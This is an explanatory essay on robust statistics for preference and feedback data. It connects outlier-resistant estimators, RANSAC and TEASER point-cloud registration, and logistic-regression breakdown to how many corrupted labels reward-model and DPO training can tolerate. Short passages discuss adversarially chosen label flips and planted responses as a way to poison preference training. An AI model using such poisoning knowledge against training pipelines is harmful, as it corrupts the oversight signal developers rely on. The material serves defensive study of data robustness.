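# Robust estimation for AI feedback and preference data: how many corrupted labels training can tolerate

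## Outliers, least squares and preference training

Robust statistics deals with data that contain errors. Most fitting methods assume that every observation came from the process being studied, so a few that did not can badly distort the result. Statisticians have designed estimators that resist such observations since the 1960s. Computer-vision researchers, who often align two scans using point matches that are mostly false, have developed some of these estimators considerably further.

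Developers of language models have a similar problem, because some of the feedback they train on is wrong. Once a model has learned to predict text, people or other AI models score or compare its responses, and further training makes the favoured kind of response more likely. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, cite reports that more than 25% of the feedback in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a public collection of human comparisons, is inconsistent. Inconsistent feedback isn't necessarily wrong, since people honestly disagree about which answer is better, but 25% is far more than the share of wrong labels that least squares can safely tolerate.

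### Ten ratings

Suppose ten people rate one answer on a scale from 1 to 10. Nine give it a 2, and the tenth rating is recorded as a 10. The mean is (9 × 2 + 10) / 10 = 2.8, but the median, the middle value once the ratings are in order, is still 2.

The mean and the median respond differently to the bad rating because they minimise different quantities. The mean is the value *m* with the smallest sum of squared distances to the ratings, which makes it the simplest case of least squares. Under squared distance, each rating pulls *m* towards itself in proportion to its distance from *m*. These pulls balance at 2.8, where the nine 2s pull down with 0.8 each, 7.2 in total, and the single 10 pulls up with 7.2. The median minimises the sum of absolute distances, so every rating pulls equally hard at any distance, and the nine 2s keep the median at 2. If the scale had no top and the bad rating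 were 1,000, the mean would rise to 101.8 and the median would not move.

The false 10 is an *outlier*, a data point not produced by the process being modelled. The *corrupted fraction*, written ε, is the share of the data that is wrong, by accident or by design; here it is 0.1. The *breakdown point* of an estimator is the smallest corrupted fraction that can make its estimate useless. Mizera and Müller (1999), in *Breakdown Points and Variation Exponents of Robust M-Estimators in Linear Models*, make this exact for linear regression: let an opponent replace *M* of the *N* observed values with anything at all, and find the smallest *M*/*N* that can send the estimate to infinity. For least squares the answer is 1/*N*. One bad value is enough, however large the dataset. The median holds out until about half the values are bad, and that is roughly the ceiling for any estimator that shifts along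 with its data, because a wrong majority whose members agree with one another looks just like a right one. (Registration methods in computer vision get past one half where the false matches do not agree among themselves.)

Breakdown describes the worst case, while *influence* measures how far an estimate moves when a tiny share of one kind of bad data is added. Influence can take three shapes.

- Under squared error influence is unbounded, since a point twice as far off pulls twice as hard.
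- Under absolute error it is bounded. The pull never exceeds a fixed size, but it never goes away either.
- Under a *redescending loss* the pull falls back to zero as the point becomes more implausible.

A truncated square is the easiest redescending loss to picture. It equals the squared distance between a rating and *m*, but stops growing once the distance exceeds 3 points. At *m* = 2, the false 10 adds 9 to the total loss, and moving *m* slightly does not change that, so the 10 has no pull on *m*. A smooth alternative is log(1 + *u*²), where *u* is the distance; its slope rises at first and then falls towards zero.

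Redescending losses can create bad local minima, which matters a lot for neural networks. The truncated square has a second local minimum at *m* = 10, where the one bad rating fits perfectly and the nine good ones count as outliers. The total loss there is 81, compared with 9 at the global minimum, so a search over all values of *m* rejects it, but a search that starts nearby and only moves downhill will stay there. Mizera and Müller warn that their high breakdown points belong to the global minimum, and they know of examples in which moving a single data point sends a local minimum to infinity. Gradient descent on a language model is not guaranteed to find the global minimum, so a breakdown theorem for a redescending loss does not automatically cover a model trained with it.

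Another old remedy is *trimming*, which excludes from the fit the points judged most likely to be harmful. AI developers already do this by hand. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five people judge each pair of responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). They kept the three judgments closest to one another and removed the 10% of tasks where even those three spanned more than two points. For example, a task with judgments of −3, −1, 2 and 3 would be removed because its closest three span four points. Agreement between annotators, on a measure where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.489 to 0.843. Removing disagreement was bound to raise this figure somewhat, so the increase is weak evidence that the remaining labels are right.

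### From feedback to a loss function

To train a model on feedback, we first turn the feedback into a loss, a number that training reduces. The choice of loss depends on the form of the label. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) pairs right-or-wrong labels with cross-entropy, numerical ratings with squared error, and comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss. Each loss is used to fit a *reward model*, usually a language model with one extra layer that turns a prompt *x* and a response *y* into a single score *r*(*x*, *y*).

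Ratings need the least explanation. If an annotator gave the response a score *s*, the loss is

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2 .$$

This is the ten-ratings example again, with a neural network where *m* used to be.

A *preference pair* holds less information. It consists of two responses to one prompt and a label for which is better. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests a polite apology with a new deadline, and the other suggests telling the professor you were busy. The label records that the first response was preferred, but not by how much.

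To get from wins to scores, developers assume something about how annotators choose. In the derivation that Zeng and colleagues take from the economics of discrete choice, the annotator perceives each response's true reward plus some random noise and picks whichever comes out higher. If the noise terms are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the chance that one response beats another is

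$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

This is the *Bradley–Terry model*, where σ is the logistic function. The probability depends only on the difference in reward. A difference of 0 gives each response an even chance of being preferred, and a difference of 2 gives the better one an 88% chance, so about 12 in 100 honest labels will name the worse response. These mistakes are not outliers, which are labels that the assumed process did not produce, but nobody can tell an honest mistake from an outlier by looking at a single pair.

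The *margin* is the model's score for the response labelled better, $y_w$, minus its score for the other, $y_l$. Fitting by maximum likelihood gives the loss

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

which is small when the margin is large and positive. A margin of 2 costs 0.13 and a margin of −2 costs 2.13.

In the original recipe a second stage follows. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to earn high reward, with a penalty for drifting away from a frozen reference copy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. They start from a known fact: the policy π (the language model viewed as a distribution over responses) that best trades reward against drift is the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of the reward. Solving that relation for the reward gives

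$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\rho(x,y)+\beta\log Z(x),$$

where ρ(*x*, *y*) is the response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference, β sets the strength of the penalty, and *Z*(*x*) is a normalising sum over all possible responses. Nobody can compute *Z*(*x*) in practice. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels as soon as one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry loss yields direct preference optimization, or *DPO*:

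$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\rho_\theta(x,y_w)-\beta\log\rho_\theta(x,y_l)\Big).$$

Here θ stands for the parameters being trained, and ρ_θ is the same ratio with the model being trained as the policy. The expression in the large brackets is again a margin, computed from scores that the language model itself implies. The update gives each pair a weight between 0 and 1, which is largest when the model currently ranks the two responses against the label. It therefore treats a pair that the model has yet to learn the same way as a pair with a wrong label.

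### Where squared error is in use

Most preference training uses the logistic loss. Lambert (2025) writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that most preference tuning uses Bradley–Terry models, and *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes the same loss as the default for reward modelling from pairs. DPO also uses it. Squared error is still used in two places, but the usual concern that outliers distort least-squares fits does not fully apply to either.

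One is the regression reward model, which predicts ratings directly and is competitive with Bradley–Terry models. Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same prompts and responses, using RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. A regression model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, a plain Bradley–Terry model 91.5, and a version that gave more weight to strong preferences 92.7. The best result, 94.1, came from starting with the regression model and continuing with the weighted Bradley–Terry loss, and it topped the leaderboard in October 2024. Differences of a point or so on one benchmark are weak evidence about which loss is more robust to bad data.

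Even when annotators supply ratings, though, training often doesn't apply squared error to them. According to Lambert, the most common practice is to reduce the ratings to a winner and a loser, so the size of an error matters only if it changes the order. Suppose a response that deserves a 1 is recorded as a 10. Against a rival rated 6, it wins a comparison it should have lost. If it had deserved an 8, the same false 10 would have changed nothing. Some variants restore the size of the difference between ratings. For Llama 2, Meta's developers subtracted the strength of the preference inside the logistic function, so for a pair rated 5 and 2, the gap between the model's scores had to reach about 3 before the loss became small. They dropped the term for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

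The other place is a loss for preference pairs called identity preference optimization, or IPO. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed it to cure overfitting in DPO. If every label in the data says that $y_1$ beats $y_2$, the Bradley–Terry model can match those labels only with an infinite difference in reward, and DPO then drives the probability of $y_2$ to zero however strong the penalty for drift. Unanimity is easy to get by accident: when annotators prefer $y_1$ with a true probability of 0.8, three of them will all choose it about half the time. IPO gives the margin a finite target instead. Write *h* for the difference of log-ratios in the DPO formula, without the factor β. The loss is

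$$\left(h-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2,$$

with τ as the strength of the penalty. In the two-response case with a uniform reference and τ = 1, the preferred response ends up with a probability of 0.62, where DPO would give it 1.

Tang (2024) plots the two losses against the same difference of log-ratios, *h*, with DPO as a logistic curve and IPO as a parabola. IPO is therefore least squares, but the developer sets the size of the regression target, so an annotator cannot enter an extreme value such as 1,000. Swapping winner and loser can only move the target from 1/(2τ) to −1/(2τ), although the pull on the model still grows with the distance between *h* and its target.

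Whether least squares breaks down therefore matters for only some training methods. The question applies directly to regression on ratings and, in modified form, to IPO. It does not apply to the logistic loss used in most preference training, which needs its own analysis.

### Four kinds of corruption

How much bad data a method tolerates also depends on what is wrong with the data. A bare percentage means little without that.

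A gross score error, the classical case, is a rating far from what the annotator meant. Least squares has a breakdown point of 1/*N* because a real-valued measurement can in principle be wrong by any amount. On a scale from 1 to 10, however, no rating can be off by more than 9, so corrupting a fraction ε of the ratings shifts their mean by at most 9ε. Since the estimate can't go to infinity, "useless" has to mean something more practical, such as ranking a bad answer above a good one.

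A *label flip* is a preference pair recorded with its winner and loser swapped. In the simplest model, flips are random: each label has the same chance of being wrong, whatever the responses contain. Real errors rarely fit this model. Lambert notes that AI judges tend to favour longer answers and answers that resemble their own. He also describes recent datasets in which no one judges the individual pairs. The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took every winner from a large model, Qwen 3 32B, and every loser from a small one, Qwen 3 0.6B. Such a pair is flipped whenever the small model answered better, which is presumably more common on easy prompts. These errors are unintentional but systematic, so a theorem about independent flips does not cover them.

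At the same ε, label flips chosen by an adversary do more damage than random flips, because an adversary who can see the data picks the pairs whose reversal hurts training most. These flips can all bias training in the same direction instead of largely diluting the signal, as random flips on similar pairs do.

With corrupted inputs, the prompts or responses themselves are wrong, perhaps planted. Mizera and Müller show how much this matters in linear regression. If only the observed values can be bad, least absolute error tolerates up to about a quarter of them when fitting a straight line, provided the inputs are well spread, and the log(1 + *u*²) loss tolerates nearly half. If the inputs can be bad too, the tolerance of least absolute error drops to 1/*N*, no better than least squares, and so does that of every other method whose pull never declines with distance. The drop is due to *leverage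 points*, data points whose input features lie far from the rest, so that their labels can pull hard on the fit. A point's pull on a regression line is the pull from the error in its label multiplied by the size of its input, and absolute error limits only the first. Fujisawa and colleagues leave noisy responses aside, citing a proof that DPO is robust to them, but the noise they describe is irrelevant or incoherent text, which is very different from responses written to do harm.

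Binary preference labels seem naturally protected against outliers, because each label can be wrong in only one way. If ten annotators compare the same two responses and nine choose A, the Bradley–Terry fit puts A ahead by log 9, about 2.2, provided nothing else constrains the scores. With two votes for B the lead is 1.4, and it disappears only when the votes split evenly. No single vote can distort the fit the way the false 10 distorted the mean, let alone the false 1,000.

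That reassurance depends on each pair having its own independent margin, but a reward model computes all its scores from one set of weights. Flipped labels on some pairs therefore change the margins of others, and a few flips on high-leverage pairs might outweigh many correct labels elsewhere. The open questions are how large a fraction of wrong labels preference training can tolerate under each kind of corruption, and whether consensus sampling, redescending losses or trimming raise that fraction when the labels are binary and the model is a neural network.

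## Point-cloud registration with mostly wrong matches

Point-cloud registration is a good example of how some computer-vision methods find the right answer even when nine tenths of their data are wrong. The task is to align two sets of 3D points, such as two laser scans of one room from different corners. A matching program picks out distinctive points in each scan and proposes pairs that may correspond. Many of these matches are false, and *TEASER* (Yang, Shi and Carlone, 2020) describes a false-match rate of 95% as common.

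Each match pairs a point $a_i$ in the first scan with a point $b_i$ in the second. If the match is true, then

$$b_i = R\,a_i + t + \text{noise},$$

where *R* is a rotation and *t* a translation, the same for every true match. If the match is false, $b_i$ can be anywhere. A rotation and a translation have three degrees of freedom each, so there are six unknowns to find.

Least squares chooses the *R* and *t* that minimize the sum of squared distances between $b_i$ and $R a_i + t$. When every match is true, this works well and an exact formula gives the answer. False matches distort the estimate, just as the false 10 distorted the mean. If *R* were known, the least-squares *t* would be the average of $b_i - R a_i$. One match off by 50 metres would then shift the average of 100 matches by half a metre, and with 95 such matches, the five true ones would have little effect on the average.

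An obvious way to remove bad points is to fit all the data, delete the point farthest from the fit, and repeat. Bolles and Fischler, in *A RANSAC-Based Approach to Model Fitting and Its Application to Finding Cylinders*, point out that this often works when there are only a few gross errors, but that even one can defeat it. It can fail because bad points distort the fit used to identify them.

### Consensus sampling

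Fischler and Bolles (1981) reversed the procedure in *Random Sample Consensus*. Their method, RANSAC, starts from as little data as possible and then searches for more data consistent with it.

1. Draw *s* matches at random, where *s* is the smallest number that determines the model. For registration *s* = 3.
2. Compute the rotation and translation that align those three.
3. Count how many of all the matches fit that transformation to within a threshold *c*, set somewhat above the expected measurement error.
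4. Repeat many times, keep the transformation with the highest count, and refine it by least squares on the matches that agree with it.

If all three matches are true, the transformation is roughly right and most other true matches will agree with it. A single false match among the three makes the transformation arbitrary, so hardly any other matches will fit it.

The method therefore needs at least one clean sample. When a fraction ε of the matches is false, a sample of *s* is clean with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^s$, and *N* samples all fail with probability $(1-(1-\varepsilon)^s)^N$. Setting this equal to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the confidence we want, gives the number of trials:

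$$N=\frac{\log(1-p)}{\log\!\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^s\big)} .$$

For *s* = 3 and 99% confidence, 35 trials are needed when 50% of the matches are false, since one sample in eight is clean. When 90% are false, only one sample in a thousand is clean, and about 4,600 trials are needed. When 99% are false, the number is 4.6 million.

The formula slightly underestimates the number of trials needed because it assumes that every draw has the same chance of being true, when drawing one true match leaves fewer for the next draw. Schönberger, Larsson and Pollefeys (2025), in *Fixing the RANSAC Stopping Criterion*, replace $(1-\varepsilon)^s$ with the exact probability, a product of *s* shrinking fractions. With 10 true matches among 100, that raises the count from 4,600 to about 6,200. They found the approximation in nearly all published RANSAC software, where it makes programs stop too early. When they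 fitted ellipses (*s* = 5) to 100 points of which 20 were true, using the exact probability led to 49% more trials and improved the accuracy score by 4 to 6%, depending on the error allowed.

With measurement noise, three true matches that lie close together give a poor rotation, so RANSAC needs more trials. This is probably why it needed more than 100,000 trials at 90% false matches in Yang and colleagues' tests for TEASER.

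### Truncated losses and per-point weights

Counting agreement treats a match just inside the threshold as no worse than a perfect one. Cavalli, Barath and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus-Adaptive RANSAC*, describe another way to score a transformation, which is to average the errors after cutting each one off at the threshold. Doing the same with squared errors gives *truncated least squares*, which minimises

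$$\sum_i \min(u_i^2,\;c^2),\qquad u_i=\lVert b_i-R\,a_i-t\rVert .$$

This is the truncated square from the ten-ratings example, now applied to distances in space, so a match that is off by more than *c* has no pull. (Researchers have also used it to rank items from pairwise comparisons.)

Truncation makes the optimisation problem much harder. Each match can be included or excluded, so an exhaustive search over *n* matches must consider 2ⁿ combinations, and the general problem is NP-hard in the number of unknowns. The problem is easy with a single unknown, because each measurement is compatible with an interval of values and the set of compatible measurements changes only at the ends of these intervals. So *n* measurements produce at most 2*n* − 1 sets to try.

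The *Geman–McClure loss* is a smooth relative:

$$\ell(u)=\frac{c^2u^2}{c^2+u^2}.$$

The loss behaves like *u*² for small errors and levels off at *c*² for large ones. A point's influence on the fit grows until its error reaches about 0.58*c*, then falls towards zero.

Both losses have a second description that turns out to be useful for computing them. Yang, Antonante and colleagues (2020), in *Graduated Non-Convexity for Robust Spatial Perception*, take it from earlier work by Black and Rangarajan. Give every point a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and charge a penalty Φ(*w*) for lowering it. Then

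$$\ell(u)=\min_{0\le w\le 1}\big[\,w\,u^2+\Phi(w)\,\big].$$

For truncated least squares the penalty is *c*²(1 − *w*). The bracket is then a straight line in *w*, so its minimum lies at one end: *w* = 1 costs *u*², *w* = 0 costs *c*², and the cheaper of the two is exactly the truncated square. For Geman–McClure the penalty is *c*²(√*w* − 1)², and the best weight is

$$w=\left(\frac{c^2}{c^2+u^2}\right)^{2}.$$

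A match off by *c* gets a weight of 1/4, and one off by 10*c* gets about 1/10,000. Minimising a robust loss is therefore the same as fitting weighted least squares while choosing a weight for each point.

That suggests a simple algorithm: fit the model with the weights fixed, recompute the weights from the errors, and repeat. But if the initial fit is bad, the true matches have large errors and keep getting low weights.

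### Graduated non-convexity

*Graduated non-convexity* deals with the bad start by switching the robust loss on slowly. For Geman–McClure, it replaces *c*² with μ*c*²:

$$\ell_\mu(u)=\frac{\mu c^2u^2}{\mu c^2+u^2}.$$

When μ is very large, this is close to *u*², which has no flat region where a point stops influencing the fit. At μ = 1 it is the original loss. Yang and colleagues begin with an ordinary fit in which all weights are 1, find the largest error $u_{\max}$, and set μ to $2u_{\max}^2/c^2$. They then update the weights, refit, and divide μ by 1.4, repeating these steps until μ drops below 1.

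With that starting value, the worst match gets a weight of (2/3)², or 0.44, so the first round hardly separates good matches from bad ones. If its error stays at 100*c*, its weight falls to about 10⁻⁸ over some 30 rounds. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the largest error and doesn't depend directly on the share of false matches. For truncated least squares, the method gives full weight to errors below a lower cut-off and no weight to errors above an upper one. Both cut-offs approach *c* as the rounds proceed.

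Yang and colleagues tested both versions on registration with 100 matches from a standard scan of a rabbit figurine. Both versions worked with up to 80% false matches and failed at 90%, as did RANSAC. At 80%, they took 22 and 23 milliseconds, while RANSAC took 218. Across several tasks, the reported tolerance is 70–80%. This tolerance was found by experiment and is not guaranteed, because the method can still end in a local minimum.

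RANSAC's failures in these tests were due more to its trial limits than to its logic. In the rabbit test it was allowed 1,000 trials, but by the formula it needed 4,600 at 90% false matches. Yang and colleagues also aligned points to a mesh, a surface built from flat faces, where RANSAC needed 12 matches per sample. It failed at 50% false matches with a limit of 10,000 trials, but by the formula it needed about 18,900. Graduated non-convexity tolerated 80% false matches on the same task because it doesn't have to draw a sample free of false matches.

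### TEASER

TEASER (truncated least squares estimation and semidefinite relaxation) breaks the problem into smaller ones and adds a way to check the answer.

TEASER first subtracts matches from each other. The translation cancels in $b_j-b_i$, much as *Z*(*x*) cancelled in the derivation of DPO. Rotation doesn't change lengths, so comparing the length of $b_j-b_i$ with that of $a_j-a_i$ removes the rotation too. This leaves the scale factor, if one scan may be larger than the other. TEASER estimates this single number exactly by trying every set of compatible measurements.

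TEASER next builds a graph with the matches as nodes and connects two matches when their lengths agree with the estimated scale. Because all true matches agree with one another, they form a clique, a group in which every node is connected to every other. TEASER keeps the largest clique and discards the rest. In a test with 1,000 matches at a known scale, this step alone cut the share of false matches to below 10%.

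To estimate the rotation, which is the difficult part, TEASER relaxes the truncated problem into a semidefinite program, a convex problem that can be solved to its global minimum. If the solution is a matrix of rank one, it is provably also the best solution of the original truncated problem. Solving the program took about 20 minutes for 100 measurements, so a faster version, TEASER++, runs graduated non-convexity first and then checks whether the result is optimal. A proof of optimality guarantees the best rotation under the truncated loss, but this is the true rotation only if the correct matches form the largest group that agree with each other. After the rotation, TEASER estimates the translation one coordinate at a time.

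With a known scale and 1,000 matches, TEASER tolerated 99% false matches. RANSAC reached 98% when given a minute and about a million trials. With an unknown scale and 100 matches, TEASER failed at 90%. MIT's *Polynomial-time Robust Registration with Extreme Outlier Rates*, a short summary of the work, gives the 99% figure without saying that the scale was known. The scale probably matters so much because it has to be estimated from pairs of matches. Ten true matches among 100 produce only 45 pairs of true matches out of 4,950, so when 90% of the matches are false, about 99% of the pairs are outliers.

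These tests used false matches placed at random, and results on real scans are less dramatic. *Scalable 3D Registration via Truncated Entry-wise Absolute Residuals*, by Huang, Peng and colleagues, compares methods on three real datasets. On indoor scenes, RANSAC aligned 92.3% of the scan pairs and TEASER++ aligned 92.1%. On large outdoor scenes, RANSAC aligned 69% and TEASER++ aligned 96%. Memory also limits TEASER++, since a graph for 30,000 matches fills the 16 GB of an ordinary laptop. The paper's method truncates absolute errors instead of squared ones and searches for the global minimum directly. It aligned ten million matches, 99.8% of them randomly false, with a rotation error of 0.07 degrees.

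### Why more than half the matches can be wrong

A tolerance of 99% is compatible with the ceiling of one half because that ceiling applies when the bad data may agree with each other, and in these experiments they almost never do.

Registration can tolerate mostly false matches partly because the model has only six unknowns. Three true matches determine the transformation, and the other true matches can be used to confirm it. If 99.8% of ten million matches are false, 20,000 are still true, which is plenty to confirm the transformation.

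Registration can also tolerate mostly wrong matches because true matches agree within a known, very tight bound. In the TEASER tests, Yang and colleagues scattered false points through a sphere of radius 5 and accepted errors of up to about 0.055. A false match therefore fits a given transformation by chance less than once in 700,000 cases. Practically none of 990 false matches should support any particular wrong answer, apart from the few used to compute it, so ten true matches are enough to outnumber them.

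Yang and colleagues prove that three true matches are enough for TEASER to recover the exact transformation, however many false matches there are. This holds if the measurements have no noise, the false matches are random, and TEASER's own checks on its solution succeed.

Registration tolerates fewer false matches when they agree with each other. An adversary can copy the first scan, move it by some wrong rotation and translation, and supply matches that fit the copy perfectly. Suppose 40 of 100 matches are true. Any method that looks for the largest agreeing group will find those 40 if the other 60 are scattered, but it will return the wrong answer if all 60 fit the same wrong transformation. Against such an adversary, the guarantee for TEASER requires at least three more true matches than false ones, so the tolerance drops back to just under half.

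False matches can agree with one another even without an adversary. A building with identical windows at regular intervals could produce many matches that are all shifted by one window. Bolles and Fischler warned about a similar problem in fitting a plane to points from several surfaces, where points from different surfaces can happen to line up. Difficulty therefore depends on whether the true matches outnumber the largest group of false matches that agree, and the overall share of false matches is a poor measure of it.

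### Minimal subsets in reward-model training

The simplest reward model to try RANSAC on is a linear head. A frozen language model turns each response into a list of numbers, and training fits one weight per number. The list typically has 4,096 numbers for a model with around 8 billion parameters, so a minimal sample has *s* = 4,096 labels, all of which must be right. The table gives the number of trials needed for a 99% chance of drawing at least one clean sample.

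| Sample size *s* | 0.1% wrong | 1% wrong | 10% wrong | 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (registration) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 35 |
| 12 (mesh alignment) | 2 | 3 | 14 | about 18,900 |
| 4,096 (linear reward head) | 275 | about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ | about 10¹⁸⁸ | about 5 × 10¹²³³ |

At 0.1% wrong labels, the method requires fitting 275 linear heads, which takes little compute. At 1%, it requires 3.5 × 10¹⁸ fits, which is infeasible. Correcting for drawing without replacement raises that number to about 5 × 10²³ for a dataset of 10,000 labels with 100 wrong. If the 25% of inconsistent feedback reported for HH-RLHF were all wrong, the method would require about 10⁵¹² fits. These counts are for a linear head, whereas training the whole network would involve billions of parameters.

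Even a clean sample would be of little use. For ratings, 4,096 equations in 4,096 unknowns usually have one solution, but it fits the noise in honest ratings exactly and may predict badly elsewhere. Preference labels are worse, because each one shows only which response should score higher. If the feature differences of the 4,096 pairs are linearly independent, some set of weights fits any pattern of labels, including flipped ones. The Bradley–Terry loss then keeps falling as those weights grow, so there is no single best fit to test against the other labels.

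Agreement is also much weaker evidence for ratings and labels than for registration. On a 10-point scale, a random rating falls within one point of a typical prediction about 30% of the time. A binary label agrees with an unrelated reward model about half the time. Registration can tolerate more than half of its matches being wrong because false matches scatter, but flipped binary labels agree with each other, since each can be wrong in only one way. If 60% of labels are flipped at random and the rest are right, a reward model that reverses every correct preference matches 60% of the data, while the correct model matches 40%.

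Searches of arXiv turn up no attempt to run RANSAC on preference data, though several methods share some of its ideas. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) trains ten reward models on all the data and averages their margins for each pair. A low average suggests that the label is wrong. Flipping the labels of the 20% of pairs with the lowest averages improved the resulting reward model. But all ten models were trained on the same wrong labels, whereas RANSAC needs some of its fits to use only correct data.

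*RIME* (2024), a method for reinforcement learning from noisy preferences, filters out pairs whose loss exceeds a threshold derived from an assumed bound on the loss of correctly labelled pairs. This is closer to truncation than to consensus sampling, and it is riskier with binary labels than with distances, because a large loss may come from a correct but surprising label or from a pair the model hasn't learned yet. *Robust Subjective Visual Property Prediction from Crowdsourced Pairwise Labels* (2015) is closer to consensus. It fits all the image comparisons together and looks for labels that conflict with the overall ranking, instead of taking a majority vote on each pair.

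Consensus sampling could still work for a very small reward model. If the reward were a weighted sum of ten attribute ratings, such as accuracy and clarity, ten numerical scores would determine the weights, and 80 trials would be enough if 25% of the scores were wrong. For anything near the size of a normal reward head, graduated non-convexity, which weights each point, is more promising because its computation doesn't grow exponentially with the number of parameters. It needs a solver that finds the best weighted fit. Weighted least squares does this for a linear head trained on ratings, but a full neural network has no such solver.

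Some evidence suggests that the weights can work with many unknowns. Yang and colleagues used them to reconstruct a robot's path, which requires estimating every position along the route, and the weights tolerated 90% outliers on one of two datasets. But the errors in those tests affected only claims that the robot had returned to an earlier place. The record of its movement from each position to the next stayed intact, so the method always had a connected set of good measurements. The nearest equivalent in preference training would be a set of comparisons that someone had already checked.

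## Logistic regression with a few badly placed labels

Statisticians already know a good deal about how bad labels affect the simplest reward model, a linear head on a frozen language model, because fitting one to preference pairs is an old problem under another name. Write *h*(*x*, *y*) for the features that the frozen model computes for a response, and *w* for the weights of the head, so that the score is *w* · *h*(*x*, *y*). The Bradley–Terry loss on a preference pair is then

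$$-\log\sigma(w\cdot v),\qquad v=h(x,y_w)-h(x,y_l).$$

This is logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from numerical inputs. The input is the feature difference between two responses, and the outcome is which one won. Flipping a label turns *v* into −*v*. Ordinary logistic regression also has an intercept, a constant added to every prediction. The reward head doesn't need one because a constant added to both scores cancels in the margin.

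A logistic fit can fail in two ways. It *explodes* when the weights grow without limit and every predicted probability becomes 0 or 1. It *collapses* when the weights shrink to zero and the inputs stop affecting the prediction, so a collapsed reward model gives every response the same score.

### Why added outliers cause collapse and not explosion

Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck (2002), in *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator*, proved that adding outliers to a dataset can shrink the fitted slopes toward zero but can't make them grow without bound. The outliers may have any input values, but their labels must be 0 or 1, since an analyst would spot anything else as a typing error.

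The proof that the fit can't explode compares it with the zero fit. With all weights at zero, every observation gets a probability of one half and costs log 2. The *n* original observations and *m* outliers therefore cost (*n* + *m*) log 2 in total, wherever the outliers lie. The proof assumes that the original data *overlap*, which means that every possible decision boundary leaves at least one observation on the wrong side. Whatever direction the weights point in, then, some original observation is wrong by at least a fixed amount δ. Weights of length *M* turn that error into a margin of −*M*δ or worse, which costs more than *M*δ. Once *M*δ exceeds (*n* + *m*) log 2, the zero fit is cheaper, so the best fit must satisfy

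$$\lVert w\rVert\le\frac{(n+m)\log 2}{\delta}.$$

The loss on an observation is never negative, so outliers can't make the fitted weight vector grow without bound. Adding more outliers raises the limit on its length, but the limit stays finite however many are added.

The proof of collapse constructs the outliers. Suppose the model has *p* parameters: an intercept and *p* − 1 slopes, the weights on the inputs. Go a very long way out along each input axis and add two observations at the same spot, one labelled 0 and the other 1. That makes 2(*p* − 1) outliers. Now take any fit whose slopes are not tiny. If its decision boundary passes well clear of even one of these spots, the model is confident there, and one of the two labels contradicts it at a higher cost than the zero fit's total. The boundary can escape this only by passing close to all the spots at once. But then it lies far from the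 original data, so the model confidently predicts the same label for every original observation. At least one of those predictions is wrong, which again costs too much. Only slopes near zero remain, and moving the spots farther out forces them as close to zero as one likes. The breakdown point is therefore at most

$$\frac{2(p-1)}{n+2(p-1)},$$

which goes to zero as the dataset grows.

The first of these results surprised researchers. Künsch, Stefanski and Carroll, in *Conditionally Unbiased Bounded Influence Estimation in General Regression Models*, had noted that a point's influence grows in proportion to its inputs, without limit. According to Croux and colleagues, Künsch and his coauthors also claimed that adding extreme outliers could send the estimate to infinity. Unbounded influence doesn't imply this, because the estimate can move very fast towards zero and stop there.

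Statisticians disagree about whether a collapse should count as breakdown. Croux and colleagues concede that "breakdown" sounds odd for an estimate that moves to the centre of its range. The *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* notes that Davies and Gather raise the same question about logistic regression, and it recommends following the spirit of the definition instead of its letter. After all, an estimator that ignored the data and always returned zero would be perfectly stable. For reward models, it seems clear that a collapse should count as breakdown in practice, because nobody can train a language model on a score that is the same for every response.

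### Moving one outlier, then adding eleven

Croux and colleagues tested the theory on a well-known set of 39 observations from a breathing experiment. The outcome is whether blood vessels in the skin of the fingers narrowed (vaso-constriction) after a breath, and the two inputs are the logarithms of the breath's volume and rate. The fitted slopes are 5.2 and 4.6, so deeper and faster breaths make narrowing more likely. The researchers then added a fortieth observation, labelled "yes", with both inputs set to *s*, and refitted the model for many values of *s*.

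At large positive *s* the new point changed almost nothing, because the model already predicted "yes" there with near certainty, so the point's pull was close to zero despite its distance. At large negative *s* the label contradicted the prediction, and the slopes fell towards zero. Classification accuracy got close to 50%, no better than guessing. Croux and colleagues call an observation a *bad leverage point* when, like this one, it is both far from the other inputs and on the wrong side of the boundary. Both conditions matter because the pull is the length of the input multiplied by the probability that the model gives to the other label.

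Their simulation used 1,000 samples of 100 observations, each with two inputs whose true slopes were 0.141. They added 11 outliers to every sample. The outliers had reversed labels and inputs spread about three times as widely as the rest. On average, the fitted slopes dropped by more than four fifths, to about 0.02. Accuracy on the original observations fell much less, from 63.8% to 59.4%.

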